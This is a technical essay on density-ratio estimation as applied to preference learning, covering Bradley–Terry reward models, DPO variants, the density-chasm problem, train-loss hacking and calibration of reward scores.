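Comparisons must also link all the responses. If labellers compare A only with B, and C only with D, each pair has its own free constant, and the labels contain no information about how A compares with C. A neural network will still score all four by generalising, but the labels can't be used to check how it scores one pair relative to the other.

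### Winners and losers taken separately

The pair identity simplifies to saying that the score is the log of the winners' density over the losers' density, provided that winner and loser are independent draws from p⁺ and p⁻. D(a, b) is then p⁺(a)p⁻(b), so the pair ratio splits into one factor for each response.

Ordinary labelling does not meet that condition. The two responses may be independent before the comparison, but afterwards the loser depends on the winner. In the example, the loser is C in 13% of the records where A wins and in 24% of those where C wins.

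The separate distributions of winners and losers determine each response's win rate. Let v(y) be the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ, counting a comparison with an identical response as an even chance. The winners' density is 2μ(y)v(y) and the losers' is 2μ(y)(1 − v(y)), so their ratio is v(y)/(1 − v(y)).

| Response | True reward | Win rate v | Share of winners | Share of losers | Log ratio |
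|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

The log ratios put the responses in the right order, because a higher reward always means a higher win rate, but they compress the differences. A and C differ by 2 in reward but by only 1.73 in log ratio. Larger gaps between rewards make the compression worse. If the rewards were 0, 10 and 20, C would lose almost no comparisons except half of those with copies of itself. Its win rate would be about 5/6 and its log ratio about 1.61, and a higher reward would barely raise either. Unlike the pair ratio, this ratio also depends on μ, because a response wins less often against better competition.

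*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this mistake when it derives DPO by treating the winner as a draw from the distribution of chosen responses and the loser as a separate draw from π_ref. On that assumption, the score is the log ratio of the chosen density to the reference density, and preference training amounts to imitating the chosen responses. With real comparisons, preference training and imitation give different results. In the example, C makes up 47% of the chosen responses, but DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference gives it a probability of 67%.

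Xiao and colleagues' method is less open to this objection because it drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and uses LSIF to fit a ratio directly to the chosen and rejected responses. In their tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the supervised model's 75% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO. The marginal ratio is evidently a usable training signal, though it is a different quantity from the Bradley–Terry reward.

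*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) deliberately uses marginal distributions, for data in which several responses to a prompt are ranked by quality. It fits the ratio between the density of responses that appear as the higher-ranked alternative and the density of those that appear as the lower-ranked one. With two responses and noise-free rankings, this ratio equals F/(1 − F), where F is the share of responses with lower utility. A response at the 90th percentile therefore has a ratio of 9 whether it is slightly or vastly better than the responses below it. A Bradley–Terry score has no finite optimum on the same labels, because the lower-utility response is never ranked above the higher-utility one.

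Their theorem therefore guarantees the order of the responses but not the size of the differences between them. In the experiments, a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one version of the method beat the untuned model in 81% of comparisons, against 57% for a ranked form of DPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 55% and 49%.

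### Preferences as a distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, interpret the score as a log density with no explicit denominator. They assume an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* and prefers a to b with probability p*(a)/(p*(a) + p*(b)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with r = log p*. If every pair can occur in the data, the training loss is smallest when e^r is proportional to p*. They checked this with a simulated annotator whose p* was one-dimensional and had two peaks. A small network trained on 32,768 comparisons recovered both peaks.

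This is the policy identity again, with β = 1 and a uniform reference. The choice of reference matters a good deal for text because a sentence's probability is a product over its tokens, so it shrinks with length. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as p*. The simulated annotator preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to those of 30 or more in 97% of pairs, even though the model had learned to write long ones. When they used log probability per token instead, the figure fell to 5%.

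The paper's analysis of DPO shows the same dependence. If annotators judge a response relative to how likely the pretrained model π_pre was to write it, DPO can recover p* exactly. If they follow the original choice rule, DPO produces a policy proportional to π_pre · p*^(1/β), a compromise between the pretrained model and the annotator. Both accounts can produce identical comparisons, so no number of labels would show which is correct. Comparisons identify score differences, and converting these into a distribution requires choosing a reference.

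### When no score fits

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of A beating C equal the log odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model as a special case of a wider one, in which each response has a random score and the higher draw wins. Other score distributions break this addition rule, sometimes only slightly. With normally distributed scores, if A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, A beats C 97.7% of the time, while Bradley–Terry predicts 96.6%.

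Disagreement between labellers is more serious. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two people rating coffee, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot, with no record of who gave which label. Suppose the first person's rewards for iced, lukewarm and hot coffee are 4, 3 and 0, and the second person, who gives 60% of the labels, has rewards of 0, 3 and 4. In the pooled data, lukewarm beats iced 68% of the time and hot 54% of the time, so it ranks first although it is neither person's favourite. The log odds are also inconsistent, because hot beats iced with log odds of 0.39, while the other two comparisons imply 0.58.

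The same thing happened with a language model trained on a mixture of two simulated annotators, one preferring short sentences and the other long ones. The tuned model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did.

Cyclic preferences are the extreme case. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. Each pair has log odds of 1.10, so the three add up to 3.30 around the cycle, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. If all pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If the dataset contains no pairs of A and C, the model fits the data perfectly but predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, when the true figure is 25%. When the model is misspecified, the fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs the developers sampled.

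In all these cases, the density ratio between a record and its mirror image, D(a, b)/D(b, a), still equals the odds that a beats b, and a model that takes both responses as input could learn it. But its log can no longer be written as the difference of two scores. The classifier identity still holds because it never involved comparisons. The policy identity also holds, but only for the fitted reward, so a policy can be exactly optimal for scores that misrepresent the labels.

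### Other losses for the same ratio

Since DPO is logistic ratio estimation, other estimators can take its place. In Bregman preference optimisation, Kim and colleagues work with R = e^(−u), where u is the gap by which the policy's implied reward favours the winner. The usual ratio loss contains an average over swapped pairs, and swapping turns R into 1/R, so the loss needs only the records themselves:

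E[ f′(R)R − f(R) − f′(1/R) ].

Each choice of f gives a loss on a single pair. The last three columns below show how strongly that loss pushes u upwards when the current gap is −3, 0 or 3.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Push at u = −3 | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| KLIEP | e^(−u) − u | 21 | 2 | 1.05 |
| LSIF | e^(−2u) − 2e^u | 807 | 4 | 40 |

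The logistic, KLIEP and LSIF losses all have their minimum at the correct log odds when each pair has many labels, but most pairs have only one. With one label, the logistic loss does little to widen the reward gap once the order is clearly right, while KLIEP keeps widening it and LSIF's gradient grows with the gap. Neither KLIEP nor LSIF has a lower bound, which makes them prone to the train-loss hacking that Kato and Teshima describe. LSIF also has a very large gradient on a mislabelled pair when the model is confident about that pair.

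The results of Kim and colleagues fit this picture fairly well. On a dialogue dataset with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's responses to the human-preferred ones 48.5% of the time. KLIEP scored the same and LSIF scored 50.5%. A rescaled version of Basu's power divergence did clearly better, at 57%. It starts training with the same gradient as DPO and has an extra parameter that controls how much weight confident pairs receive. On summaries it reached 61%, against DPO's 47%. Changing the estimator alone therefore made little difference, and most of the gain came from reweighting the pairs.

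A later comparison in *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. Averaged over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the rescaled version scored 58.3 against 59.3 for DPO on Mistral 7B, and 65.7 against 66.2 on Llama 3 8B, both larger models than those tested earlier. These benchmarks measure general ability rather than preference, so the results do not contradict the earlier win rates, but they give no sign of a general advantage.

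### Two language models as a reward model

The policy identity also works in reverse. Any two language models define a reward, which is the log of the ratio between their probabilities for a response. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, tested this on 100 pairs of Llama models and 121 pairs of Mistral models. They divided a stronger model's probability by a weaker one's and measured how often the resulting score agreed with human-verified choices on RewardBench, a test for reward models. Agreement was near 50%, no better than guessing, when the two models were about equally well aligned, and it rose steadily as the gap in alignment widened.

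One result of the experiment looks like evidence against the identity. Xu and colleagues tested models trained with several rounds of DPO, each round using the previous model as its reference. The identity suggests dividing each model's probabilities by those of its immediate predecessor, but dividing by those of the original base model gave more accurate scores.

This result is consistent with the identity. If training reached its optimum, the ratio to the predecessor recovers the reward for that one round, which may predict human choices poorly. Log ratios add up across rounds, so the ratio to the base model combines the rewards of every round with whatever supervised training contributed. A sum of several noisy signals could well be more accurate than the last one alone, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

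With instructions added for each type of question, the density ratio from the best pair of models matched the human choices 82.6% of the time. A density ratio between two models can therefore serve as a good reward model without any new preference labels. Its accuracy comes from the earlier training that made one model better than the other.

### Safety labels and single tokens

Two extensions from 2026 alter the ratio. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) subtracts a penalty C from the reward of any unsafe response. This multiplies the optimal policy's ratio between two responses by e^(−C(s_w − s_l)/β), where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. With the logistic loss, this reproduces SafeDPO, an existing method whose safety margin had been heuristic.

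A large C makes training unstable, so the practical version swaps the labels whenever the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops pairs in which both are unsafe. In the altered data a safe response always beats an unsafe one, so the ratio for such pairs is infinite and the theorem for the original labels no longer applies directly. The method still gave the best combination of helpfulness and safety among the methods tested, on two small models. But results collapsed when the loss put much more weight on pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser.

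*TokenRatio* applies the policy identity to each token. Tokens partway through different responses follow different text, so each has its own Z, and log Z no longer cancels as it does between whole responses to the same prompt. The method therefore has to estimate a correction for every pair of prefixes, either with a small extra network or from KL divergences. It also assumes that a preference between whole responses holds at every step, although labellers never compared partial responses. On the same six benchmarks, the better of its two variants averaged 61.0 on Mistral 7B and 70.5 on Llama 3 8B, 1.7 and 4.3 points above DPO.

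## Why ratios between distant distributions are hard to estimate

Most guarantees for ratio estimators assume that the ratio is bounded, without specifying how large the bound may be. When two distributions are far apart, the largest ratios are very large, and samples of ordinary size contain almost no information about them. In high dimensions, small differences are enough to put two distributions that far apart.

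### How dimension creates distance

Let p and q be normal distributions in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate and means that differ by ½ in every coordinate. The best classifier that sees only one coordinate can tell which distribution a point came from only 60% of the time. But the coordinates are independent, so their KL divergences add up to d/8 nats. The best classifier that sees all d coordinates has accuracy Φ(√d/4), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

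| Dimensions | KL (nats) | Best accuracy | Median ratio for a draw from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 60% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 79% | 3.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 94% | 148 |
| 160 | 20 | 99.92% | 485 million |
| 400 | 50 | 99.99997% | 5 × 10²¹ |

Text behaves similarly, because the KL divergence between two language models is a sum over tokens. An average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 200 tokens.

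At 160 dimensions, the ratio still averages one under q, but half of that average comes from outcomes that q produces about once in eight billion draws. With 10,000 draws from q, the sample average of the true ratio will usually be below 0.1. Methods that fit a ratio by matching averages then rely on sample averages that are far from the true ones.

### The density chasm

A classifier can separate distant distributions almost perfectly and still give a poor estimate of their ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. To see how it arises with the logistic loss, suppose a model of the 160-dimensional problem returns a constant c times the true log ratio.

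| c | Median estimate for a draw from p | Logistic loss per example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| ½ | 22,000 | 0.0041 |
| 1 | 485 million | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0031 |

Going from no information to the correct log ratio lowers the loss by 0.69. Halving the correct log ratio makes a typical ratio estimate 22,000 times too small but raises the loss by only 0.0018. The loss is nearly flat over a huge range of ratios because almost every example is far on the correct side of the boundary. Only the rare examples near the boundary help determine the scale. With 100 samples from each distribution, there is an 86% chance that none falls on the wrong side. In that case, increasing the scale c always lowers the loss, so no finite c minimizes it.

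Misspecified models and poor optimisation can also spoil an estimate, so Rhodes and colleagues designed an experiment that excludes both. In it, p and q are one-dimensional normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 10⁻⁶ and 1 respectively. The true log ratio is 13.8 − kx², with k about 5 × 10¹¹. The researchers gave the model this form and the correct constant, which left only k to estimate, and searched a grid for the best value. With 10,000 samples, the value of k that minimised the loss was still far from the true one.

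The true ratio exceeds one only within about 5 × 10⁻⁶ of zero, and there is a 4% chance that at least one of 10,000 draws from q lands there. The nearest draw is typically about 10⁻⁴ from zero, which is a hundred standard deviations of p. Any curve that is high on the samples from p and low from that nearest draw outward therefore classifies every sample correctly. By a rough calculation, the minimiser in a typical sample is about a hundredth of the true k, which makes the estimated peak about ten times too wide.

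In the range of sample sizes that Rhodes and colleagues tested, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. They found the same inefficiency with other common classification losses. A chain of easier comparisons through intermediate distributions did better with 100 samples than the single comparison did with 100,000.

Rhodes and colleagues estimated from their experiments that the problem begins at a KL divergence of about 20 nats. One test compared a standard normal distribution with a normal distribution whose coordinates come in pairs with correlation 0.8. Each pair contributes 0.51 nats, so the divergence reaches 20 nats at about 80 dimensions, and above that level the single-ratio estimates became severely inaccurate. The 20-nat threshold is only a rule of thumb, since the estimate in the one-dimensional experiment failed even though KL(p‖q) was just 13.3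 nats.

A nearly flat loss also puts little pressure on a network to learn more than one difference between the distributions. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) argues that learning a single visible difference can be enough to bring such a loss close to its minimum, so the network exaggerates that difference and misses the rest. The paper's benchmark uses pairs of images that each contain several handwritten characters. When Rhodes and colleagues ran it with nine characters instead of four, a simple classifier's accuracy at reading the characters from the learned features fell by 20–60% for the single-ratio methods.

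*Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists several recent methods that bridge the gap, for example with intermediate distributions or a shared transformation of the data. But poor overlap can still cause problems for newer estimators. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) presents a method built on flow models, which turn noise into data step by step, and warns that it may perform poorly when the two distributions share little support. The paper suggests plotting the estimated log ratios, which explode in such cases. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments in which classifier-based estimates were severely biased when overlap was poor or the two samples differed in size.

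### Limits on any method

Part of the difficulty does not depend on the estimator. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) considers any procedure that reports a lower bound on KL(p‖q) and is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distributions are. Given N samples from q, and even with p known exactly, such a procedure reports a bound of at most log N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

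The proof replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The ratio of p to this mixture is never above N, so the KL divergence is at most log N. But at least a quarter of the time, N draws from the mixture all come from q, which makes them indistinguishable from a sample of q. A procedure that often returned more than log N for q would therefore also do so for the mixture, where that value would be too high.

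The limit is 9.2 nats with 10,000 samples and 13.8 with a million. Certifying the 20 nats between the 160-dimensional normal distributions would take 485 million samples. Ozair and colleagues restate the theorem for the more common case in which both distributions are known only through samples.

The theorem applies to procedures that must work whatever the distributions are. If a statistician knows that both distributions are normal with unit variance, 1,000 samples from each are enough to estimate the two means and put the divergence at about 20.2 nats, give or take 0.3. Without that knowledge, no procedure could certify more than 6.9 nats from the same data. The theorem also limits only what can be guaranteed, so an estimate without a guarantee may still be good. McAllester and Stratos propose such an estimator and report realistic results for large values. An assumption about the shape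 of the ratio makes accurate estimates possible across a large gap, but the samples cannot confirm that assumption in the gap itself.

A related result concerns averages of the ratio. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, suppose that the true ratio is already known and that one only wants to average it over n samples from q. They prove that

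Var[ sample average of w* ] ≥ (e^(KL(p‖q)) − 1)/n.

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the exact variance, which is the chi-squared divergence divided by n and can be much larger. In the 160-dimensional example, the bound is 485 million divided by n, while the exact variance is about 2 × 10¹⁷ divided by n. Several popular estimators of the KL divergence contain this average, so its variance affects them even when they have learned the ratio perfectly.

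Song and Ermon clip the ratio between e^(−τ) and e^τ before averaging, which reduces variance but adds bias. With τ = 5, the clipped ratio in the example averages about 0.02 under q, although the true average is 1. Their estimator subtracts the log of the clipped average, so it would give 23.9 nats instead of 20.

Averaging the log of a known ratio is much easier. Under p, the log ratio in the example has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6.3, so 1,000 samples give the mean to within about 0.2. However, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) points out that for some distributions the log ratio varies so much that its average is unreliable, even when the ratio is known precisely.

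### Kitazawa's error bounds

The results so far concern divergences and averages. Kitazawa bounds the error in the ratio itself, measured as

error_k = ( E_q[ |w − w*|^k ] )^(1/k),

which for k = 2 is the root-mean-square error. The upper bound shrinks as N^(−1/d), with the heavy cost in high dimensions described earlier. The lower bound has the same rate and adds a factor that depends on the KL divergence. For large N it reads

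error_k ≥ N^(−1/d) · [ (1/c₁) · e^( (k−1)/k · KL(p‖q) − 1 ) − c₂D ].

Here c₁ > 1 limits how fast the true log ratio changes, c₂ limits how fast the estimate changes, and D is the width of the region that contains the outcomes. For k = 1 the exponential does not depend on the divergence. For k = 2 it is e^(KL/2 − 1), which is 1 when the divergence is 2 nats and about 400 when it is 14 nats.

The informal statement of the theorem has the divergence the other way round, as KL(q‖p), while the formal version puts the numerator distribution first. Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, shows that the formal version is right:

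E_q[ w*^k ] = E_p[ w*^(k−1) ] = E_p[ e^((k−1) log w*) ] ≥ e^((k−1) · KL(p‖q)).

The direction of the KL divergence can matter enormously. For the one-dimensional pair that Rhodes and colleagues used, KL(p‖q) is 13.3 nats and KL(q‖p) is about 5 × 10¹¹ nats. With k = 2, the exponential should be a lower bound on the quantity, which equals 309. The exponential is 286 with KL(p‖q), the correct direction, and e raised to the power of 250 billion with KL(q‖p).

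The lower bound has more serious problems. When c₂D exceeds the first term, as it does in nearly every case, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, since an error can't be negative. The theorem concerns estimates that match the true ratio at the sample points, which fill the region as N grows. Such an estimate must rise from at most 1 to the largest ratio, R, so c₂D is at least R − 1. The first term is at most R/e, so c₂D exceeds it whenever R is above about 1.6, which includes every pair of distributions more than half a nat apart.

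The theorem also assumes that the log ratio differs between any two points by at least a fixed fraction of the distance between them. No real-valued function can do this in two or more dimensions, since it would have to be continuous and take a different value at every point. The theorem requires at least three dimensions, so its conditions can't be met. The Jensen step still holds, and it shows that the true ratio becomes exponentially large on average as the divergence grows, but not that the ratio becomes harder to estimate in proportion to its size.

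Kitazawa's experiments have a similar ambiguity. In the first set, neural networks estimated ratios between normal distributions in five dimensions from 10,000 samples, at divergences from 1 to 14 nats. The average absolute error rose mildly with the divergence, while the errors for k = 2 and k = 3 rose steeply. But in the simplest of these problems, the root-mean-square size of the true ratio is e^KL, which rises from 7.4 at 2 nats to 1.2 million at 14, so an estimator that was always 10% off would show the same steep rise. The experiments also can't test the direction of the KL term, because KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are equal in that simplest problem.

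A second set of experiments held the divergence at 3 nats and compared 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, with up to 16,000 training samples. All three kinds of error grew with the dimension. Because the divergence stayed the same, this is better evidence that higher dimension makes estimation harder, and it shows that this happens well below 20 nats.

### Training-loss hacking

A flexible network can fail to estimate the ratio even when the two distributions are identical. Suppose p and q are both uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so the true ratio is 1 everywhere. The LSIF loss, ½E_q[w²] − E_p[w], is −0.5 at the true ratio. In a finite sample no point from p coincides with a point from q, so a network could set w to 1,000 on every sample from p and to 0 on every sample from q. Its training loss would be −1,000, and a larger w on the samples from p would lower it further.

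This would not work with exact averages, because raising w near the samples from p would also raise E_q[w²]. The average over the training data does not include that increase when no sample from q lies close enough. This causes train-loss hacking, which Kato and Teshima distinguish from the density chasm because it can occur when the true ratio is small.

The problem occurs even with the logistic loss, which has a lower limit. In the uniform example, the network can reduce the logistic loss from 1.39 at the true ratio towards zero by sending w to infinity on one sample and to zero on the other. Capping the network's output doesn't solve the problem either. When Kato and Teshima tried it, the estimates tended to stick at the cap.

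Their correction uses an assumed upper bound B on the true ratio. For any constant κ below 1/B, the difference q(x) − κp(x) is positive everywhere. So for any non-negative function of w, the average under q minus κ times the average under p cannot be negative when the averages are exact. If it turns negative on the training data, the network is exploiting the sample. Kato and Teshima rearrange the loss to isolate this difference and replace it with zero whenever it is negative. For LSIF this gives

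max( 0, ½E_q[w²] − ½κE_p[w²] ) − E_p[ w − ½κw² ].

In the uniform example B is 1, and κ = 0.5 is allowed. The true ratio still has a loss of −0.5, but setting w to 1,000 on the samples from p now gives a loss of about 249,000. A memorising network gets its lowest loss, −1, by setting w = 2 there. Memorising can therefore still achieve a lower loss than the true ratio, but raising w beyond 1/κ no longer reduces the loss. Kato and Teshima also suggest reversing the gradient step whenever the isolated difference is negative, though they got similar results without it.

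In the paper's experiments, the method worked with a loose value of B, but a κ far below 1/B can hurt performance. This limits the method's use across a density chasm. The ratio between the 160-dimensional normal distributions has no upper bound, and a B large enough to cover typical draws from p would put κ at about two in a billion. The network could then memorise ratios of up to half a billion.

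### From the ratio to its logarithm

Most of these results concern the ratio, but a reward score is the logarithm of a ratio, so different errors matter. If the true ratio is e²⁰ and the estimate is e¹⁹, the ratio is wrong by about 307 million, but the score is wrong by 1. Kitazawa's errors for k above 1 are dominated by the largest ratios, so they are a poor measure of how accurate the scores are.

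In preference training, Song and Ermon's variance bound applies to the constant Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy and to importance weights on old preference data, but not to scores. Since e^(r/β)/Z is the ratio π*/π_ref, an estimate of Z from n samples has a relative variance of at least (e^(KL(π*‖π_ref)) − 1)/n.

The flatness of the logistic loss also applies to reward models, since the Bradley–Terry loss has the same form and the table above varied the log ratio itself. Noisy labels give some protection because they make a true density chasm between winners and losers unlikely. If labellers prefer the more popular response 84% of the time on every pair, the KL divergence between the preference records and their mirror images is only 1.1 nats. For the divergence to reach 20 nats, labellers would have to disagree with the majority only about once in 485 million comparisons.

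Training-loss hacking can happen even when the two distributions are close. Most pairs have a single label, so a flexible reward model can perfectly separate the recorded comparisons from the same comparisons with their labels reversed, however noisy the labels are. It can then lower its loss by widening the differences between scores, which may make the scores overconfident.

The limit of McAllester and Stratos also has a counterpart for scores. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, study the average of a log ratio under a third distribution. The mean reward of a policy has this form. If labellers mark single responses as good or bad, with densities p⁺ and p⁻, the mean score of a policy π is, up to a constant,

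E_π[ log(p⁺/p⁻) ] = KL(π‖p⁻) − KL(π‖p⁺).

One of their theorems states that, with high probability, a reliable interval for this average is at least KL(π‖p⁺) + KL(π‖p⁻) − 2 log N wide. This bound holds when π is known and p⁺ and p⁻ have to be learned from N samples each, which is closer to a reward model's situation. The proof uses the mixture argument again, once for p⁺ and once for p⁻. They state the theorem for a different case, where p⁺ and p⁻ are known and only π has to be sampled, but it can't be true in general there. If p⁺ and p⁻ are identical, the average is zero for every π, and an interval of almost no width is correct.

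If a policy is 12 nats from both distributions and we have 1,000 samples of each, the interval is at least 10 nats wide. The labels are then consistent with people liking nearly everything the policy writes, and also with people disliking nearly all of it. A reward model still gives each of the policy's responses a definite score, but that score depends on how the network generalises, and we can't tell from the labels whether it generalises correctly.

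## What the theory predicts about overconfident reward scores

Ratio theory gives a reason to expect overconfident scores even on responses similar to the training data, and even where labellers often disagree. The argument has five steps.

1. Preference training estimates the density ratio between the preference records and the same records with winner and loser swapped.
2. Most pairs of responses get a single label. The data then contain the record (a, b) but not (b, a), so the two samples have no outcomes in common, however often people would disagree about the pair.
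3. A flexible network can give the recorded winner the higher score in every pair, including pairs that the labeller got wrong.
4. Once it has done so, doubling every score lowers the training loss, and doubling again lowers it further. No finite scores minimise it.
5. The gaps therefore grow past the log odds that a large group of labellers would show.

This is training-loss hacking applied to preferences. Kato and Teshima suggest that earlier work on density ratios rarely discussed the problem because it used linear models or shallow networks, which could not fit the two samples separately.

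Whether a network can separate the records depends on its flexibility relative to the number of labels. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of d features and the labels on n pairs are coin tosses. Unless the features line up in some special way, the weights can always fit every label when n is at most d, half the time when n = 2d, and almost never when n is much larger. A linear layer on 4,096 fixed features is therefore very unlikely to memorise noisy labels on 60,000 pairs. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, and its billions of adjustable weights make memorising far easier.

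The argument is weaker for new pairs. A network could in principle memorise its training pairs, with huge gaps between their scores, and still produce small gaps on new pairs. But the same final layer produces all the scores, so large gaps on the training pairs probably go with large gaps on new pairs.

### One comparison, one win

Suppose response a beats response b in their only comparison. The model gives this result a probability of σ(u), where u is a's score minus b's. This probability keeps rising towards 1 as u grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of u is infinite, and the estimated chance that a wins again is 100%.

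A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior, under which every win probability is equally likely, reaches a much less extreme estimate. After one win, the mean of the posterior is 2/3, which corresponds to log odds of 0.69. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the data gives the same estimate.

If that prior is right, a prediction of 2/3 has an expected loss of 0.64 on the next label, and a prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69. An overconfident model with a gap of 4 has an expected loss of 1.35, nearly twice the loss from predicting 50%, even though it ranks the pair in the more likely order.

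*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. The fitted reward gap for the first pair is within about 0.07 of the truth, but the fitted gap for the second pair is infinite, and with probability 0.27 it favours the worse response. Zhu et al. prove that for any dataset of more than 500 labels there is a three-response problem in which, at least 9% of the time, the expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, the rarely compared pair appears once on average. It appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and the worse response wins 27% of those comparisons, so both happen about 10% of the time.

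Real training stops before any gap becomes infinite. If gradient descent adjusts u alone, in small steps from zero, then u + e^u = t + 1, where t is the step size times the number of steps.

| t | Gap u | Implied chance that a wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

The gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so the model's confidence in a memorised pair mostly reflects how long training lasted.

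### Noisy labels and the density chasm

It is tempting to explain the same error by the density chasm. Human disagreement rules this out for ordinary preference data. Both responses usually come from one model, so only the labellers' judgement distinguishes winners from losers, and that judgement is noisy. If labellers pick the better response at rate p, the KL divergence between the records and their swapped copies is

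(2p − 1) log( p/(1 − p) ).

| Agreement p | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |

Even 99.9% agreement falls far short of the roughly 20 nats at which Rhodes and colleagues saw the density chasm. Reaching 20 nats would require an error rate of about two per billion labels. Labels for some pairs, such as a fluent answer and a string of gibberish, may be nearly that consistent, but the true log odds for those pairs are also enormous, so a very large gap in reward scores is not a mistake.

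The separability argument still holds despite the objection because it depends on the samples rather than the distributions they come from. At 75% agreement the two distributions are only 0.55 nats apart, but with one label per pair the samples have no records in common. Labeling each pair several times would quickly give them records in common. With five labels per pair, 24% of pairs would still be unanimous, and with ten only 6% would, but ten labels per pair would also mean the same budget covers a tenth as many pairs.

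Even unlimited labels would not guarantee correct gaps between reward scores. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, a 2026 paper, cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues for preferences that depend on a context the learner can't see. The proof shows that if developers draw pairs uniformly, the best Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their average chance of winning. It does not establish the size of the gaps between those scores.

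A chasm could still occur in two kinds of dataset. The first has labels from an AI judge or an automatic checker. A checker that runs unit tests returns the same result every time, and an AI judge may be nearly as consistent. The true log odds for such a labeller are infinite or nearly so, and a reward model with huge gaps between scores describes the labeller correctly. It is overconfident only as a model of people, who might have split 60 to 40 on the same pair.

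In the other kind, preferred and rejected responses come from different sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. If the sources differ by 0.1 nats per token, responses of 500 tokens are 50 nats apart. If the divergence is about as large in the other direction, the records and their swapped copies are 100 nats apart, since the winner and the loser each contribute. Noise in human judgement doesn't limit this gap, because the source alone determines the label. A network can then get almost every pair right from one stylistic habit of the strong model, and the nearly flat loss provides little gradient for learning about quality.

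### Measured calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by predicted probability. In each bin, they compare the average prediction with the share of cases in which the event happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A model that always predicts 95% and is right 75% of the time has an ECE of 0.20. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of reward models that score steps of reasoning, warns that a useless predictor can have a low ECE. On pairs counted in both orders, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero.

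*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching uncertainty estimates to reward scores, including ensembles. In the main experiments, the researchers trained reward models on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset built from AI feedback, and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench. The paper plots calibration for two base models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and every method had an ECE below 0.1 on both. A model with runaway gaps would have a much higher ECE. However, the researchers had already discarded every training configuration with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The result is good evidence that careful tuning can produce a calibrated reward model, but it gives little reason to expect one when developers tune only for accuracy.

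The effect of model size is less clear. *RewardUQ* reports diminishing returns from larger models on its combined measure of accuracy and confidence, and attributes them to greater overconfidence. The separability argument would predict this for more flexible networks. But the smaller models were also slightly overconfident whenever their predictions were far from 50%, and no experiment varied flexibility alone.

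In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined reward models released by other developers, using all the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response out of four. They converted the scores into each response's probability of being correct and computed ECE with ten bins. Their appendix gives this probability as a response's score divided by the sum of the four scores. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so the formula makes sense only if the scores are exponentiated first.

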